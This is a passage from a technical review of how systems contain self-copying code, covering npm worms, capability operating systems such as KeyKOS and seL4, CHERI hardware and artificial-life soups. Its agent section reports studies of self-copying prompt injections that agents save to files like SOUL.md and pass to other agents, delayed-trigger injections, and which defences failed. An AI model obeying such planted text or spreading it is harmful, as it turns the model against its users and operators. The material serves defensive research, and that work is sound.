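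A designer can have each interpreter also enforce the rule at its own level, for instance by refusing unsigned scripts. In 2025, Linux added a feature that lets an interpreter check with the operating system whether it may run a given file. This protects only interpreters whose developers use the feature.

Macro viruses showed early and on a large scale why opening a document should not automatically run code inside it. Microsoft Word documents can contain small programs called macros, and in the 1990s some of these ran as soon as a user opened the file. Macro viruses spread widely from 1995, and the Melissa virus of 1999 overloaded company email systems. Microsoft added warnings, but it did not begin blocking macros by default in files from the internet until 2022. It briefly reversed that change after users complained, since many businesses depend on macros.

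### Worms in a package registry

In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, GitHub's public registry for sharing JavaScript code. On 16 September KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, and CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) put the number at over 500.

Installing a package could automatically run scripts inside it, so nothing separated receiving code from executing it. A stored credential was also enough to publish a new version without anyone confirming the release. Write-or-execute memory did not help, because the scripts ran in an interpreter. Publisher signatures would have helped little, because the infected versions came from the real publishers' accounts.

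*How GitHub plans to secure npm after recent supply chain attacks* reports that GitHub removed more than 500 packages and announced that anyone publishing from their own machine would have to use two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* adds tokens with narrower permissions and wider use of trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from an approved build system instead of relying on a long-lived token. iTnews' *GitHub acts on npm security after Shai-Hulud worm attack* reports that FIDO, a stronger login standard, would replace older tokens and one-time codes. These measures restrict who can publish a copy of the worm, but they don't stop install scripts from running.

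More worms followed in 2026. One in February involved 19 packages and also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm* reports that CanisterWorm reached nearly 50 packages in March. The ChainDrop worm in August was much larger. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives the security firm Aikido's figure of more than 1,300. Some counts may include several versions of one package. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's title measure the packages' popularity, not how many machines ran the worm.

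Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in May attackers published 639 malicious package versions in one hour. npm now scans each package at publication and holds it for 5 to 15 minutes. Each generation of a worm must clear the hold before the next can start, which limits the worm to at most 4 to 12 generations an hour. In September, however, four packages passed the scan carrying a worm payload that researchers had already documented.

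Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, writes that such worms went "from novel to ordinary" during the year. He lists the short-lived credentials used in trusted publishing among those that can start a worm, so trusted publishing reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### Agents that read everything as one text

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and acts through tools, such as a file editor or a messaging service. The model receives its operator's instructions and the web pages or emails it is working on as one stream of text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) notes that a compiler skips the comments in source code, but a language model may treat them as instructions. Text that hijacks a model in this way is called a prompt injection.

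A self-copying prompt is an injection that leads an agent to save the text and pass it on to other agents. The agent writes the copy with its own tools, and the copy runs whenever a model reads it.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested prompts that spread between agents in two settings. In the first, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started infected and could only send messages. At the end, a language model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. A prompt promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas spread more widely.

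The other setting was a chain of up to ten meetings between pairs of agents. Their conversations were wiped after each session, so the prompt survived only if it was saved in a file. SOUL.md was loaded automatically into the agent's instructions at every start, and the agent could edit it. Agents with a copy in SOUL.md infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% when the copy was in another file, mostly because those agents never tried to pass it on.

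If a copy succeeds with probability p at each meeting, it tends to spread when an infected agent meets more than 1/p others. That threshold is about two agents for copies in SOUL.md and about six for copies in other files. Making SOUL.md read-only might slow the spread considerably, but agents that meet many others could still spread it. The comparison is uncertain because only 12% of infected agents used other files, and those agents may have differed in other ways.

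A paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas made them almost completely immune, even to new prompts evolved to overcome it. On a simulated social network, prompts that relied on text alone failed to spread.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, found written warnings much less effective. They attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, on an isolated testbed. With four models, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials without a defence and in 37% with the strictest warning they took from public templates. The two studies used different warnings and models, and some of Zhang's attacks arrived through add-on packages instead of conversation, so it is unclear which difference matters most. The team also tested controls outside the model:

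| Stage of the cycle | No defence | Shell commands restricted | Sandbox that discards file changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt saved in the agent's configuration | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful command run | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt passed on to another agent | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the damage but barely affected the copying, because agents saved the prompt through a separate file tool. The sandbox worked because nothing written in it lasted beyond the session, so the agent would presumably also lose any useful notes it kept there. None of the 82 public configuration files that the team could read had the sandbox switched on.

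*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule closer to write-or-execute for files. An agent may write untrusted content to a file, but the system will not load that file into the model's context while the agent can still take risky actions, such as sending messages. The system also seals the files that hold the agent's core instructions against changes. Like the soup rule against running tapes that other programs have written, this closes the gap in which data is written first and run later.

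They prove that no self-copying prompt can complete its cycle under these rules, assuming that the system checks every such read and treats everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. The rules don't protect agents outside the system. They blocked every attack the pair had demonstrated, but the pair tested them on only one framework and haven't reported how much the rules slow it down.

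### Models trained to tell instructions from data

Another approach is to train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Meta-SecAlign, an openly released model trained this way, gives untrusted text its own labelled section of the input. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecPO* that its training method limits its security by keeping the new model close to the original even on inputs that contain an injection, where the original is insecure.

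They start from two requirements for an ideal model. It should answer an injected input exactly as it would answer the clean version, and it should answer clean inputs exactly as the original model does. Together these give

π_ideal(· | injected input) = π_original(· | clean input),

where π stands for a model's probabilities over possible answers. The trainers insert the injections themselves, so they always have the clean version and can compute the right-hand side. They use it as the reference in training. They also train on stronger attacks, which another model refines over as many as 240 attempts.

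On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks with the defence, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate among three attacks that adapt to the defence was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Performance on nine ordinary benchmarks did not noticeably fall. The attack figures count hijacked tasks rather than copies, so they don't directly show how far a self-copying prompt would spread.

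Attack success rates from different papers are not always directly comparable. *Heads of Security* (2026) measured a 5% attack success rate for Meta-SecAlign-70B on the InjecAgent benchmark, while the test setup used by the model's developers gives 0.5%. Much of the gap comes from differences in prompt layout and scoring method.

Training a model to resist injected instructions can also leave it open to delayed attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that Meta-SecAlign-70B cut the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero, but 11.8% of attacks still succeeded when the planted text told the model to wait for a later message. The text stayed in the conversation history until an innocent message from the user triggered it.

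Other researchers mark the boundary more explicitly. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's input layer, which represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers. It rotates the list by 90 degrees when the word belongs to data, so the same word has a different list in an instruction. Versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with this change separated instructions from data better and resisted more attacks without any safety training. The tests covered only single exchanges, not the delayed attacks. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) instead wraps every instruction and piece of data in a numbered block and trains the model to carry out only instructions named in an explicit call, though nothing outside the model enforces this.

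Pant and colleagues argue that no method of this kind can be perfect if instructions and data pass through the same internal representations. They start from the best possible guess at whether a representation came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally common, this guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the distance between the two sets of representations, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. A TV of 0.98 would give an error rate of 1%.

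The paper assumes the overlap in the model's deeper layers without deriving it, so its argument is weaker there than its title suggests. The argument is also compatible with very low error rates. It does not apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to agents in which a program outside the model decides which actions to allow, as in capability systems.

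## Handing out permissions as capabilities

Isolating every program from the others also prevents them from cooperating. Capabilities instead let a designer decide separately what each program may read, write or start. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. A program can use only the resources for which it holds capabilities, and it can pass on only the capabilities it holds.

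### Tokens instead of user accounts

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1965), Dennis and Van Horn of MIT proposed capabilities for computers that run many people's programs at once. *Early Capability Architectures* credits them with introducing the word "capability" in 1966, when a journal published the work.

In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. One kind of entry lets a program execute a stretch of memory but not read it as data, and another lets it read and write but not execute. A program refers to an entry by its position in the list. If there is no entry at that position, the system suspends the program and alerts the computation that created it.

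A computation can create another and grant it some of its own capabilities. It can weaken a capability first, for example by removing write access, but it can't grant rights it lacks.

Most systems today instead run a program with all the rights of the user who started it. The Unix command `cp a b` receives two file names, so it needs permission to open files, and it could open any file the user can. With `cat < a > b`, the command interpreter opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which then needs no permission to open files itself. The two open files work much like capabilities. Cohen's viruses gained full control of Unix systems because each infected program could do whatever the person running it could.

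### Six programs and one replicator

Suppose six programs run under capability rules. Each may read and write its own memory, and the system loads a program's current code whenever somebody starts it. The table lists their other permissions.

| Program | May read | May write to | May start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | B | B |
| B | – | C, D | C |
| C | – | – | D |
| D | – | C, E | – |
| E | – | – | – |
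| F | A, B, C, D, E | – | A |

Suppose A contains a replicator. The replicator can read its own code, so it only has to write a copy and get the copy to run. A copy will run in another program's place if an infected program has permission to overwrite that program and at least one program, infected or not, has permission to start it. An uninfected program would start the altered program just as it would have started the original.

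1. A may write to B and start it, so B runs a copy, which then acts with B's permissions.
2. B may write to C and D. B may start C, and C may start D, so both run copies.
3. D may write to E, but nobody may start E, so the copy there remains inert data.
4. Nobody may write to F. It can read every copy but doesn't run what it reads.

The replicator ends up running in four programs. Removing a single permission can change the result a great deal or not at all.

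| Permission removed | Programs that run a copy |
|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D |
| B may write to C | A, B, C, D |
| C may start D | A, B, C |
| A may write to B | A |

Taking away B's permission to write to C does not protect C, because the replicator can still reach it through D. After each change, a designer therefore has to recompute everything the replicator can reach.

The same reasoning applies to larger systems. Suppose a designer hands out permissions at random among 131,072 programs, the size of a typical BFF soup. Call a permission usable if it lets one program write to another that somebody may start. By the standard theory of random networks, if programs average 0.5 usable permissions each, a planted replicator reaches about two programs, including the first. At 0.9, it reaches about ten. At two, it has roughly an 80% chance of reaching some 104,000 programs. The jump comes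 when the average passes one, because each copy then produces more than one new copy on average. Real permissions aren't random, though, and one updater that can write to every program would undo the benefit of a low average.

### Passing permissions on

These calculations assume that permissions stay fixed. Suppose the designer removes A's permission to write to B, but B can still send capabilities to A in messages. B could send A its own permissions to write to C and D. The replicator would then run in A, C and D, and the removal would have protected only B. Whether B sends them depends on its code, but a safe estimate has to assume that it does.

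Fong (2006) reports a common criticism of capabilities, that nothing prevents a receiver from passing a capability on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call it a myth that capability systems cannot confine programs. Whether a capability can spread depends on how the designer has connected the programs. In KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, a program can't send anything to another program unless it holds a capability for it. The criticism applies to programs that have a channel for passing capabilities to each other.

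EROS, a redesign of KeyKOS, added "weak" capabilities, which limit what travels along such channels. According to the University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), anything that a program fetches through a weak capability becomes read-only and weak as well. A program could search a whole library this way without gaining permission to write to any of it, so a replicator could take code from the library but couldn't put a copy of itself there.

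When EROS creates a subsystem, it can also compute whether the subsystem will be confined, and the program that requested it can learn the answer (Shapiro, 2005, *confinement with endogenous verification*). In the same exchange, Brunswick asked whether the requester could change that answer by giving the subsystem more capabilities later. It could, so the test shows only whether the subsystem is confined at creation.

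In 2000, Shapiro and Weber published a proof that EROS's test of confinement is correct. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, notes that this proof used a simpler model than the paper's own later proof and had no formal connection to the system's code. The EROS proof therefore supports the design, but a programming error could still break confinement.

### Quotas on memory and running time

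A designer can let programs copy themselves and still limit the number of copies. Dennis and Van Horn gave each paying user an allotment of resources and had the system step in when a program exceeded it. KeyKOS, in production use from 1983, turned allotments into capabilities.

Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, describe how a program gets storage from a space bank, a service that holds capabilities to pages of memory. A department that pays for a megabyte receives a bank with 256 pages of 4,096 bytes. If each copy of a replicator needs its own page, the department can have at most 256 copies. A replicator as small as a BFF tape could fit 64 copies on a page, for a total of 16,384. The limit on copies therefore depends on the size of the smallest working replicator, and a designer who overestimates that size will set the quota too high.

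A program can create smaller banks from its own bank, but this only divides up the storage it already has. Running time is limited in the same way. Every process in KeyKOS holds a capability to a meter, which allows it to run for a set amount of time, and a meter can have submeters. According to *Questions about KeyKOS*, the system suspends a process when its meter reaches zero. A thousand copies sharing a three-second meter therefore get three seconds of running time in total.

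A quota caps a population without slowing its growth. Copies that double every round would fill the 16,384 places in 14 rounds. Quotas also don't stop copies that replace existing programs instead of requesting new memory, as copies do in a BFF soup.

Quotas make it easier to remove replicators afterwards. In seL4, a small operating system kernel that also uses capabilities, programs build everything out of blocks of unallocated memory. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe in *seL4* a single system call that deletes every capability derived from such a block and reclaims the memory. An operator who confined a soup to one block could destroy the whole population at once, but any copies already sent elsewhere as data would survive.

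### What the seL4 proofs cover

The most thorough proofs about capabilities concern seL4. Sewell and colleagues proved that it has two properties, integrity and authority confinement. Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. Authority confinement means that a program can't gain more authority than a fixed policy permits. The policy is a graph much like the table of six programs, but with components in place of individual programs.

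The theorem applies only if the graph treats two components as one whenever either has complete control over the other. In seL4, a capability that lets one program start another gives it this control. In the example, A can start B, B can start C, and C can start D, so all four merge into a single component, the same group that the planted replicator reached. F stays separate, but the designer has to trust it because it can start A. Components that can send each other capabilities also have to merge, for the reason that B's messages to A illustrated.

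Sewell and colleagues use the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks but must never let information pass between them. An untrusted copy of Linux handles the traffic, and a small manager replaces that copy with a fresh one at each switch. The theorem proves a limit on what Linux can change, whatever code it runs. It doesn't cover the manager, which has enough authority to connect the two networks, so somebody has to verify the manager separately.

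Proving these two properties took about ten person-months. The proof relies on an earlier proof, which took around 25 person-years, that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Murray and colleagues then proved, for all 8,830 lines of the C code, that seL4 can also prevent information from flowing between partitions. They assume that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code are correct, but Rowhammer attacks violate the hardware assumption. The proof does not cover timing leaks, and it requires that devices do not write directly to memory.

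The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional errors in the verified code since 2009, though developers have found small defects in the parts that the proofs assume are correct. Not every property holds on every processor. The Foundation has since announced a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm, which completes the security proofs for that architecture. In July, its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible kernel crash on 32-bit Arm that could occur when a program used an outdated capability.

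These theorems limit where a replicator can write. They still allow a program to change its own memory in any way, so a replicator can multiply freely within its component. A copy can also cross to another component inside a message that the policy allows, and if the receiver runs messages as programs, the copy will run there too.

### Capabilities in the processor

Operating systems such as seL4 grant access to whole pages of memory or larger objects. CHERI, a processor design from Cambridge, turns each pointer (a value that holds a memory address) into a capability. On an ordinary processor, a program can compute any address and try to use it. A CHERI pointer also carries bounds and permissions, and the hardware invalidates any pointer that a program tries to forge. The CHERIoT project, which adapts CHERI for small embedded devices, lists among its guarantees that programs can't extend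 a pointer's bounds.

CHERI protects references to memory but doesn't ban copying. If each program's pointers covered only its own memory, the five-instruction BFF loop would fail and Ray's ancestor would run normally, just as under write protection. CHERI does hinder a program that copies itself one byte at a time, because the hardware invalidates any pointers in the copy. The copy then has the right code but no authority until another program supplies some. A replicator can avoid this by using the instructions that move whole pointers, or by getting new pointers from whichever service starts the copy.

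The hardware is only now reaching the market. CHERIoT (2025) announced its 1.0 release in November, and CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) reported the first CHERIoT chips in March. Before that, most development had used software models and reprogrammable prototype boards, according to the CHERI Alliance's *ICENI*. SCI Semiconductor, which the post's writer co-founded, makes the chips and planned mass production for 2026.

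The British government awarded the chip designer EnSilica a £5 million contract for a secure processor based on Codasip's CHERI designs, according to the CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*. Codasip (2026) announced in April that it was selling its low-end processor business to concentrate on security. The University of Cambridge is helping to standardise CHERI for RISC-V, an open family of processor designs that many manufacturers use. The ICENI chips are microcontrollers, so a designer who wants this protection on a laptop or server will probably have to wait.

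### Capabilities for language-model agents

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to protect language-model agents from prompt injection. Its capabilities are labels attached to data instead of tokens that a program holds. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python to carry it out.
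2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text such as emails.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each extracted value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Text in an email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. The text can still change a value, for example by replacing one address with another, which the policies are meant to catch.

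Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injection attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning. Some loss will probably remain, since a planner that can't read the data struggles with requests like "do what this email asks".

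In CaMeL, a self-copying prompt couldn't make the agent save it, and a policy could refuse to write anything from an untrusted source into a file like SOUL.md. But if a user asks the agent to forward an email that contains the prompt, the agent sends the prompt along as ordinary data. The receiving agent is then exposed unless it also runs CaMeL.

### Deputies, broad grants and copying services

Norman Hardy, one of the developers of KeyKOS, described a failure in 1988 involving a compiler that had permission to write to its own system directory. The directory held both the compiler's usage statistics and the billing records. A user named the billing file as the place to write debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, because it used its own authority to do something for someone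 who lacked that authority.

Capabilities prevent this if the user has to hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name. The user has no capability for the billing file and so can't pass one. Capabilities don't help if the deputy carries out a request with its own capabilities. In the example of six programs, suppose F were an updater that could write to and start every program. If F installed whatever A sent, a replicator in A could reach B, C, D and E even after the designer had removed A's permission to write to B. When computing a replicator's reach, the designer has to include every action that a deputy will take on request.

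Overly broad permissions can be hard to notice. On seL4, the first program to run holds complete authority and has to distribute it correctly before deleting itself. The security theorems apply only to the resulting system. The seL4 Foundation offers a set-up program that is proved correct for some configurations, but it only reproduces the permissions that the designer wrote down. If the designer gives one program write access to another for convenience, the proofs will guarantee that access too.

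The npm worms exploited a related weakness. An npm publishing token resembles a capability, since it identifies an account and grants the right to publish from it. But it is an ordinary string of characters, so a worm that finds one on a developer's machine can copy it and use it elsewhere. KeyKOS prevents this theft by never letting programs see the bits of their capabilities.

A trusted service can also copy a replicator, as fork does for a fork bomb. KeyKOS factories are safer because each creates only one type of process. A program with a capability to the queue factory can create as many queues as its quota allows, but it can't use the factory to copy itself. A factory that accepted any code from its caller would not prevent such copying.

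### A soup with capabilities

Nobody appears to have run an artificial-life soup under capability rules, so the case for using capabilities against replicators rests on the proofs and on analogy with Tierra and Avida, which protect memory in simpler ways.

BFF could be adapted for such an experiment. The interpreter would keep a list of permissions for each tape, outside the tape's 64 bytes, and check every write against it. A tape could overwrite its partner only if it held a capability for that partner. The copy would run with the partner's list instead of its parent's, so a replicator might copy itself into a tape with no permissions. An experimenter could vary the average number of permissions and test whether takeovers begin near one usable permission per tape, as the network calculation predicts.

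That prediction assumes fixed permissions. If tapes could pass capabilities to one another, selection would favour replicators that acquired more of them, for example by running code that made a neighbour send its list. The average could then rise above one during a run, even if the designer had set it well below one at the start.

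## Removing or rationing the ability to copy

Capabilities limit where a program may write. A designer can also restrict copying directly, either by removing copy instructions or by choosing rules that make a copy hard to build.

### Deleting a processor's copy instructions

In July 2026, Cicala and colleagues reported the effects of removing a processor's best copying instructions. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, which the 2024 study also emulated, and spread them over 32 grids. Each grid had its own arithmetic task, such as computing 2n or n² + n. Before a program ran with a partner, the simulation tested it on three inputs. Programs that failed then ran 30% of the time, while those that passed ran 70 to 100% of the time, depending on how quickly they finished. The simulation never copied a program as a reward, so a program that solved its task still had to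 copy itself to spread.

As in the 2024 runs, chains of load and push instructions took over first, and block-copy replicators later displaced them. A chain has no loop, so it needs all 32 bytes, and the number of solved tasks fell as chains spread. The block-copy replicators use the LDIR instruction and need only a few bytes. That leaves room for task code, and the number of solved tasks recovered.

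The team then made LDIR and two related instructions, LDI and LDDR, do nothing. They kept LDD, which copies a single byte, so a program has to build its own loop around it. In the runs with tasks, LDD loops still displaced the chains, though much more slowly than LDIR had. In the runs without tasks, LDD loops had not fully displaced the chains after ten million epochs, even though every program there went on to run with its partner.

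Deleting the instructions never kept the grids free of replicators, because the load-and-push chains didn't need them. It only changed which replicator came next and how soon. The tasks sped up the change because a compact replicator has space left over for the code that lets it run longer. A designer who rewards programs for useful work may therefore also be rewarding better replicators.

Cicala and colleagues suspected that the compact designs win partly because they survive mutation better. To test this, they put one example of each design through one, four or eight rounds. In each round, they changed one random byte and let the program copy itself. A trial succeeded if the last copy matched its parent exactly. With 100 trials per combination, the designs ranked in the same order for all three numbers of rounds.

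| Design | How it copies | Working bytes out of 32 | Resistance to mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block copy (LDIR) | The whole program with one instruction | 4 | Highest |
| LDD loop | One byte per pass | 11 | Middle |
| Load-and-push chain | Two bytes per pair of instructions | 32 | Lowest |

The byte counts explain most of the ranking. A random change hits working code about one time in eight in the block-copy replicator, one time in three in the LDD loop, and every time in the chain.

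Removing every instruction that can copy would take far more than this. Ordinary Z80 loads and pushes write to memory, and even subroutine calls write a return address to the stack, which in this set-up starts in the partner's half of the memory. Without any of these instructions, a program could hardly store a result.

A designer could also have the system copy programs instead of letting them copy themselves. In a control experiment, the simulation overwrote the partner with an exact copy of the first program and ignored any copying code. Programs solved the harder tasks more often than when they had to copy themselves. Success rose from 50–60% of runs to an average of over 96% on the quadratic tasks, and from 4–7% to 21–31% on the cubic tasks. Because programs multiplied only when the system copied them, the designer could stop all replication by changing one rule, provided the programs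 had no other way to write to each other.

### Cancelling copies as they happen

An interpreter can keep the copy instructions but block their effects. Knierim and colleagues tried this in their BFF dialect by limiting mergers, which they defined as copies that move two or more neighbouring bytes never before copied together. Mergers can build on each other. If AB and CD have each been copied, copying ABCD in one go makes a merger two levels deep. The team limited both the depth of a merger and its width, the number of different strings that went into it. If an interaction exceeded a limit, the system cancelled it and restored both programs.

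Replicators still appeared under these limits but no longer took over. Even a limit of two only somewhat delayed the first replicator. The team published how often replicators appeared under each limit but not how often they took over, so the figures don't show how tight a limit must be to prevent takeover. Enforcing a limit also requires recording which bytes have travelled together throughout the soup's history.

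A limit of zero rules out copying, so programs can change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Replicators emerged much more slowly under this rule, but they had appeared in 40% of runs by 50 million epochs.

Knierim and colleagues detect replicators by running each candidate program against random bytes for several generations and checking whether it reproduces most of itself. They don't state whether the ban on copying also applied during this test. If it did, each replicator would have had to rebuild most of a 64-byte program using only addition and subtraction, which seems very unlikely. The test probably allowed copying, so the replicators in the 40% of runs were probably dormant and would start to multiply as soon as somebody lifted the ban.

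Cancelling copies may even protect dormant replicators. Whenever one runs first and starts to copy, the system restores both programs, so only a partner that runs before the replicator can damage it.

As long as the ban holds, it should prevent replicators from spreading. It doesn't stop them from appearing, so anyone who moves programs from such a soup to a machine that allows copying should check them first. The ban also stops programs from moving data for ordinary purposes, such as passing a stored two-byte result to a partner or shifting a list by one place.

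### Functions that may not copy themselves

Walter Fontana and Leo Buss tried a narrower ban in the 1990s, in a project now known as AlChemy. Their soups held mathematical functions instead of byte strings. The simulation repeatedly did the following:

1. It picked two functions, A and B, at random.
2. It fed B to A and simplified the result, giving up if this took too long.
3. It added the result to the soup, put A and B back, and removed one function at random.

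The identity function often took over these soups because it returns whatever it receives. Applying it to B produces an extra copy of B, and applying it to another identity function produces an extra identity function.

Fontana and Buss then added a filter that cancelled any collision whose result matched either of the colliding functions. The soups now settled into sets of functions that produced each other, although no member copied itself. Mathis, Patel and colleagues re-ran the original code in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry* (2024) and found the same kind of sets. *First Steps towards Categorical Algebraic Artificial Chemistry* (2026) also describes these results as reproducible.

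One of the re-runs started with 1,000 random functions, and after about 35,000 collisions only four kinds remained, a takeover as complete as a single replicator's would have been. There are 16 ways to feed one of the four to another or to itself. The filter blocked four of the 16, and each of the other 12 produced one of the same four functions.

The filter failed because it checks one collision at a time, so it misses copying that takes several collisions. It also compares how functions are written, so a copier could get past it by returning a rewritten version of its input that does the same job. Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prebiotic Functional Programs* that no procedure can decide in general whether two functions behave the same on all inputs.

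The filter did not always keep out the identity function either. When Mathis and colleagues generated the starting functions by a different method, the filtered soups quickly collapsed to only identity functions. Other functions kept producing the identity function, and once it was common, the filter cancelled most of its collisions, so it stayed in the soup.

Some soups also avoided the copiers without any filter. Mathis and colleagues ran 1,000 unfiltered simulations, adding random functions to each five times. Many ended with only a few kinds of function, but some kept tens or hundreds. The team then replaced part of the final population in each of 50 runs with identity functions. Even replacing 90% destroyed only a minority of these populations, so an established population can resist many planted copiers without being designed to.

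Populations were much more vulnerable to one another. The team merged pairs of self-maintaining populations from different runs. In about 68% of the 455 pairings, neither population survived in recognisable form. One dominated in 27%, and both persisted in only 5%. Testing a soup only against single copiers would miss this kind of takeover.

The filter therefore guarantees only that no function duplicates itself or its partner in a single collision, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that nothing spreads. The filter also rules out some useful functions, such as the "amplifier functions" written by Vimal and colleagues, who rebuilt AlChemy in a modern language. An amplifier tests the function it receives and, if the function passes, returns it, which adds a copy to the soup. Otherwise the amplifier returns itself.

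The team used amplifiers to find functions that add one to a number. When at least 0.16% of the starting functions could already add one and at least 10% were amplifiers, add-one functions made up over 20% of the soup in half the runs after a million collisions. No soup without amplifiers reached 20%. The AlChemy filter would cancel an amplifier's collisions whether the test succeeded or failed, because either way the result matches one of the functions that went in. One risk is that amplifiers also multiply "trickster" functions, which pass the tests without doing the intended computation.

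### Copies that use up material

A substrate can also allow copying but make each copy use up material. *Combinatory Chemistry* (Kruszewski and Mikolov, 2020) does this with a language of three building blocks. The block I returns its input. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs and passes the third to both of the others, so it can act only if the pool already contains a second copy of the third input, which it uses up. Anything that K discards goes back into the pool. The number of blocks of each kind therefore never changes.

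Replicators still arose from a pool of separate blocks. They collected material from their surroundings, broke it down and doubled in number each generation.

Conservation does limit the number of replicators. With 10,000 blocks of each kind, a replicator containing four S and three I blocks could never exceed 2,500 copies. This works like a storage quota, but the chemistry enforces it without any bookkeeping. However, conservation hinders all programs, because any computation that needs a value twice has to wait for a second copy to appear.

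In *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021), Kruszewski and Mikolov also argue that a set of blocks in this language can produce self-reproducing structures exactly when it is capable of universal computation. The blocks S and I alone produced only structures that maintained themselves or grew. Removing K, the block that discards things, therefore prevented replicators even though S, the block that copies, was still available.

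Dropping K also removes universal computation, so the system can't run arbitrary programs. But universality and replication don't occur together in all substrates. The non-talking heads automaton is universal but hosts no replicators, and Langton's loops replicate but can't perform universal computation.

### Rules that can run backwards

In a reversible automaton, every arrangement of the cells has exactly one possible predecessor, so no information is lost. A BFF replicator could not work under such a rule, because it overwrites a random partner and destroys the partner's bytes. Copying onto a blank cell is possible, because a blank cell has no contents to preserve.

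A finite grid of N cells with k states each has k^N possible arrangements, and a reversible rule only shuffles them. If all arrangements are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely after any number of steps. Cotler and colleagues cite the same result for infinite grids. A reversible rule therefore can't create order from a uniformly random start.

This lets a designer put a strong bound on the chance of a takeover. Suppose a replicator has 12 cells with six states each, the size of Byl's loop. The chance that a given position holds this exact pattern is 1 in 6^12, or about 1 in 2.2 billion. On a grid of a million cells, the expected number of copies is about 0.0005, both at the start and after a billion steps. There are at most (eN/c)^c ways to place c separate copies on a grid of N cells, and the chance that all c are present in any one placement is 6^(−12c). The chance of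 finding ten copies at any given moment is therefore below 1 in 10^39. Counting rotated copies raises this figure, but a takeover would involve far more than ten copies, which is much less likely.

The bound also extends to a replicator planted in an otherwise random grid. About one random start in 2.2 billion has the pattern at any given place, so planting it there can make a later outcome at most 2.2 billion times more likely. The chance of ten copies therefore stays below 1 in 10^29.

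A replicator on a mostly blank grid faces no such limit. Cotler and colleagues show that some reversible automata in every dimension from two upwards can host replicators that are also universal computers. Any one-dimensional automaton can be embedded in a reversible automaton with more dimensions, so they embed their own one-dimensional version of von Neumann's machine. They only conjecture that universal replicators also exist in one-dimensional reversible automata. Kenichi Morita and Katsunobu Imai had earlier built self-replicating loops in a two-dimensional reversible automaton.

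A reversible substrate therefore guarantees that replicators won't take over a uniformly random memory, but the guarantee doesn't cover blank or partly ordered memory, which most computers have.

The same reasoning applies to a soup if every interaction between two tapes can be undone, because the whole soup then also moves only between equally likely arrangements. SUBLEQ comes fairly close to this, since adding a number back undoes a subtraction. That may be another reason its random soups stayed random.

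Reversible automata can still be general-purpose computers, but their programs may not erase anything. A program has to keep every intermediate result or undo the steps that produced it, which takes extra memory or running time. Clearing a block of memory for reuse, as operating systems routinely do, would break reversibility and the guarantee that depends on it.

### Values that a program may use only once

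Programming languages can also restrict copying through types, which are labels that determine what a program may do with a value. Mathis and colleagues proved that a soup of typed functions can follow any network of chemical reactions, including S + F → 2S, the formula that the 2024 study used for a BFF replicator. Ordinary types therefore don't prevent a soup from containing something that multiplies.

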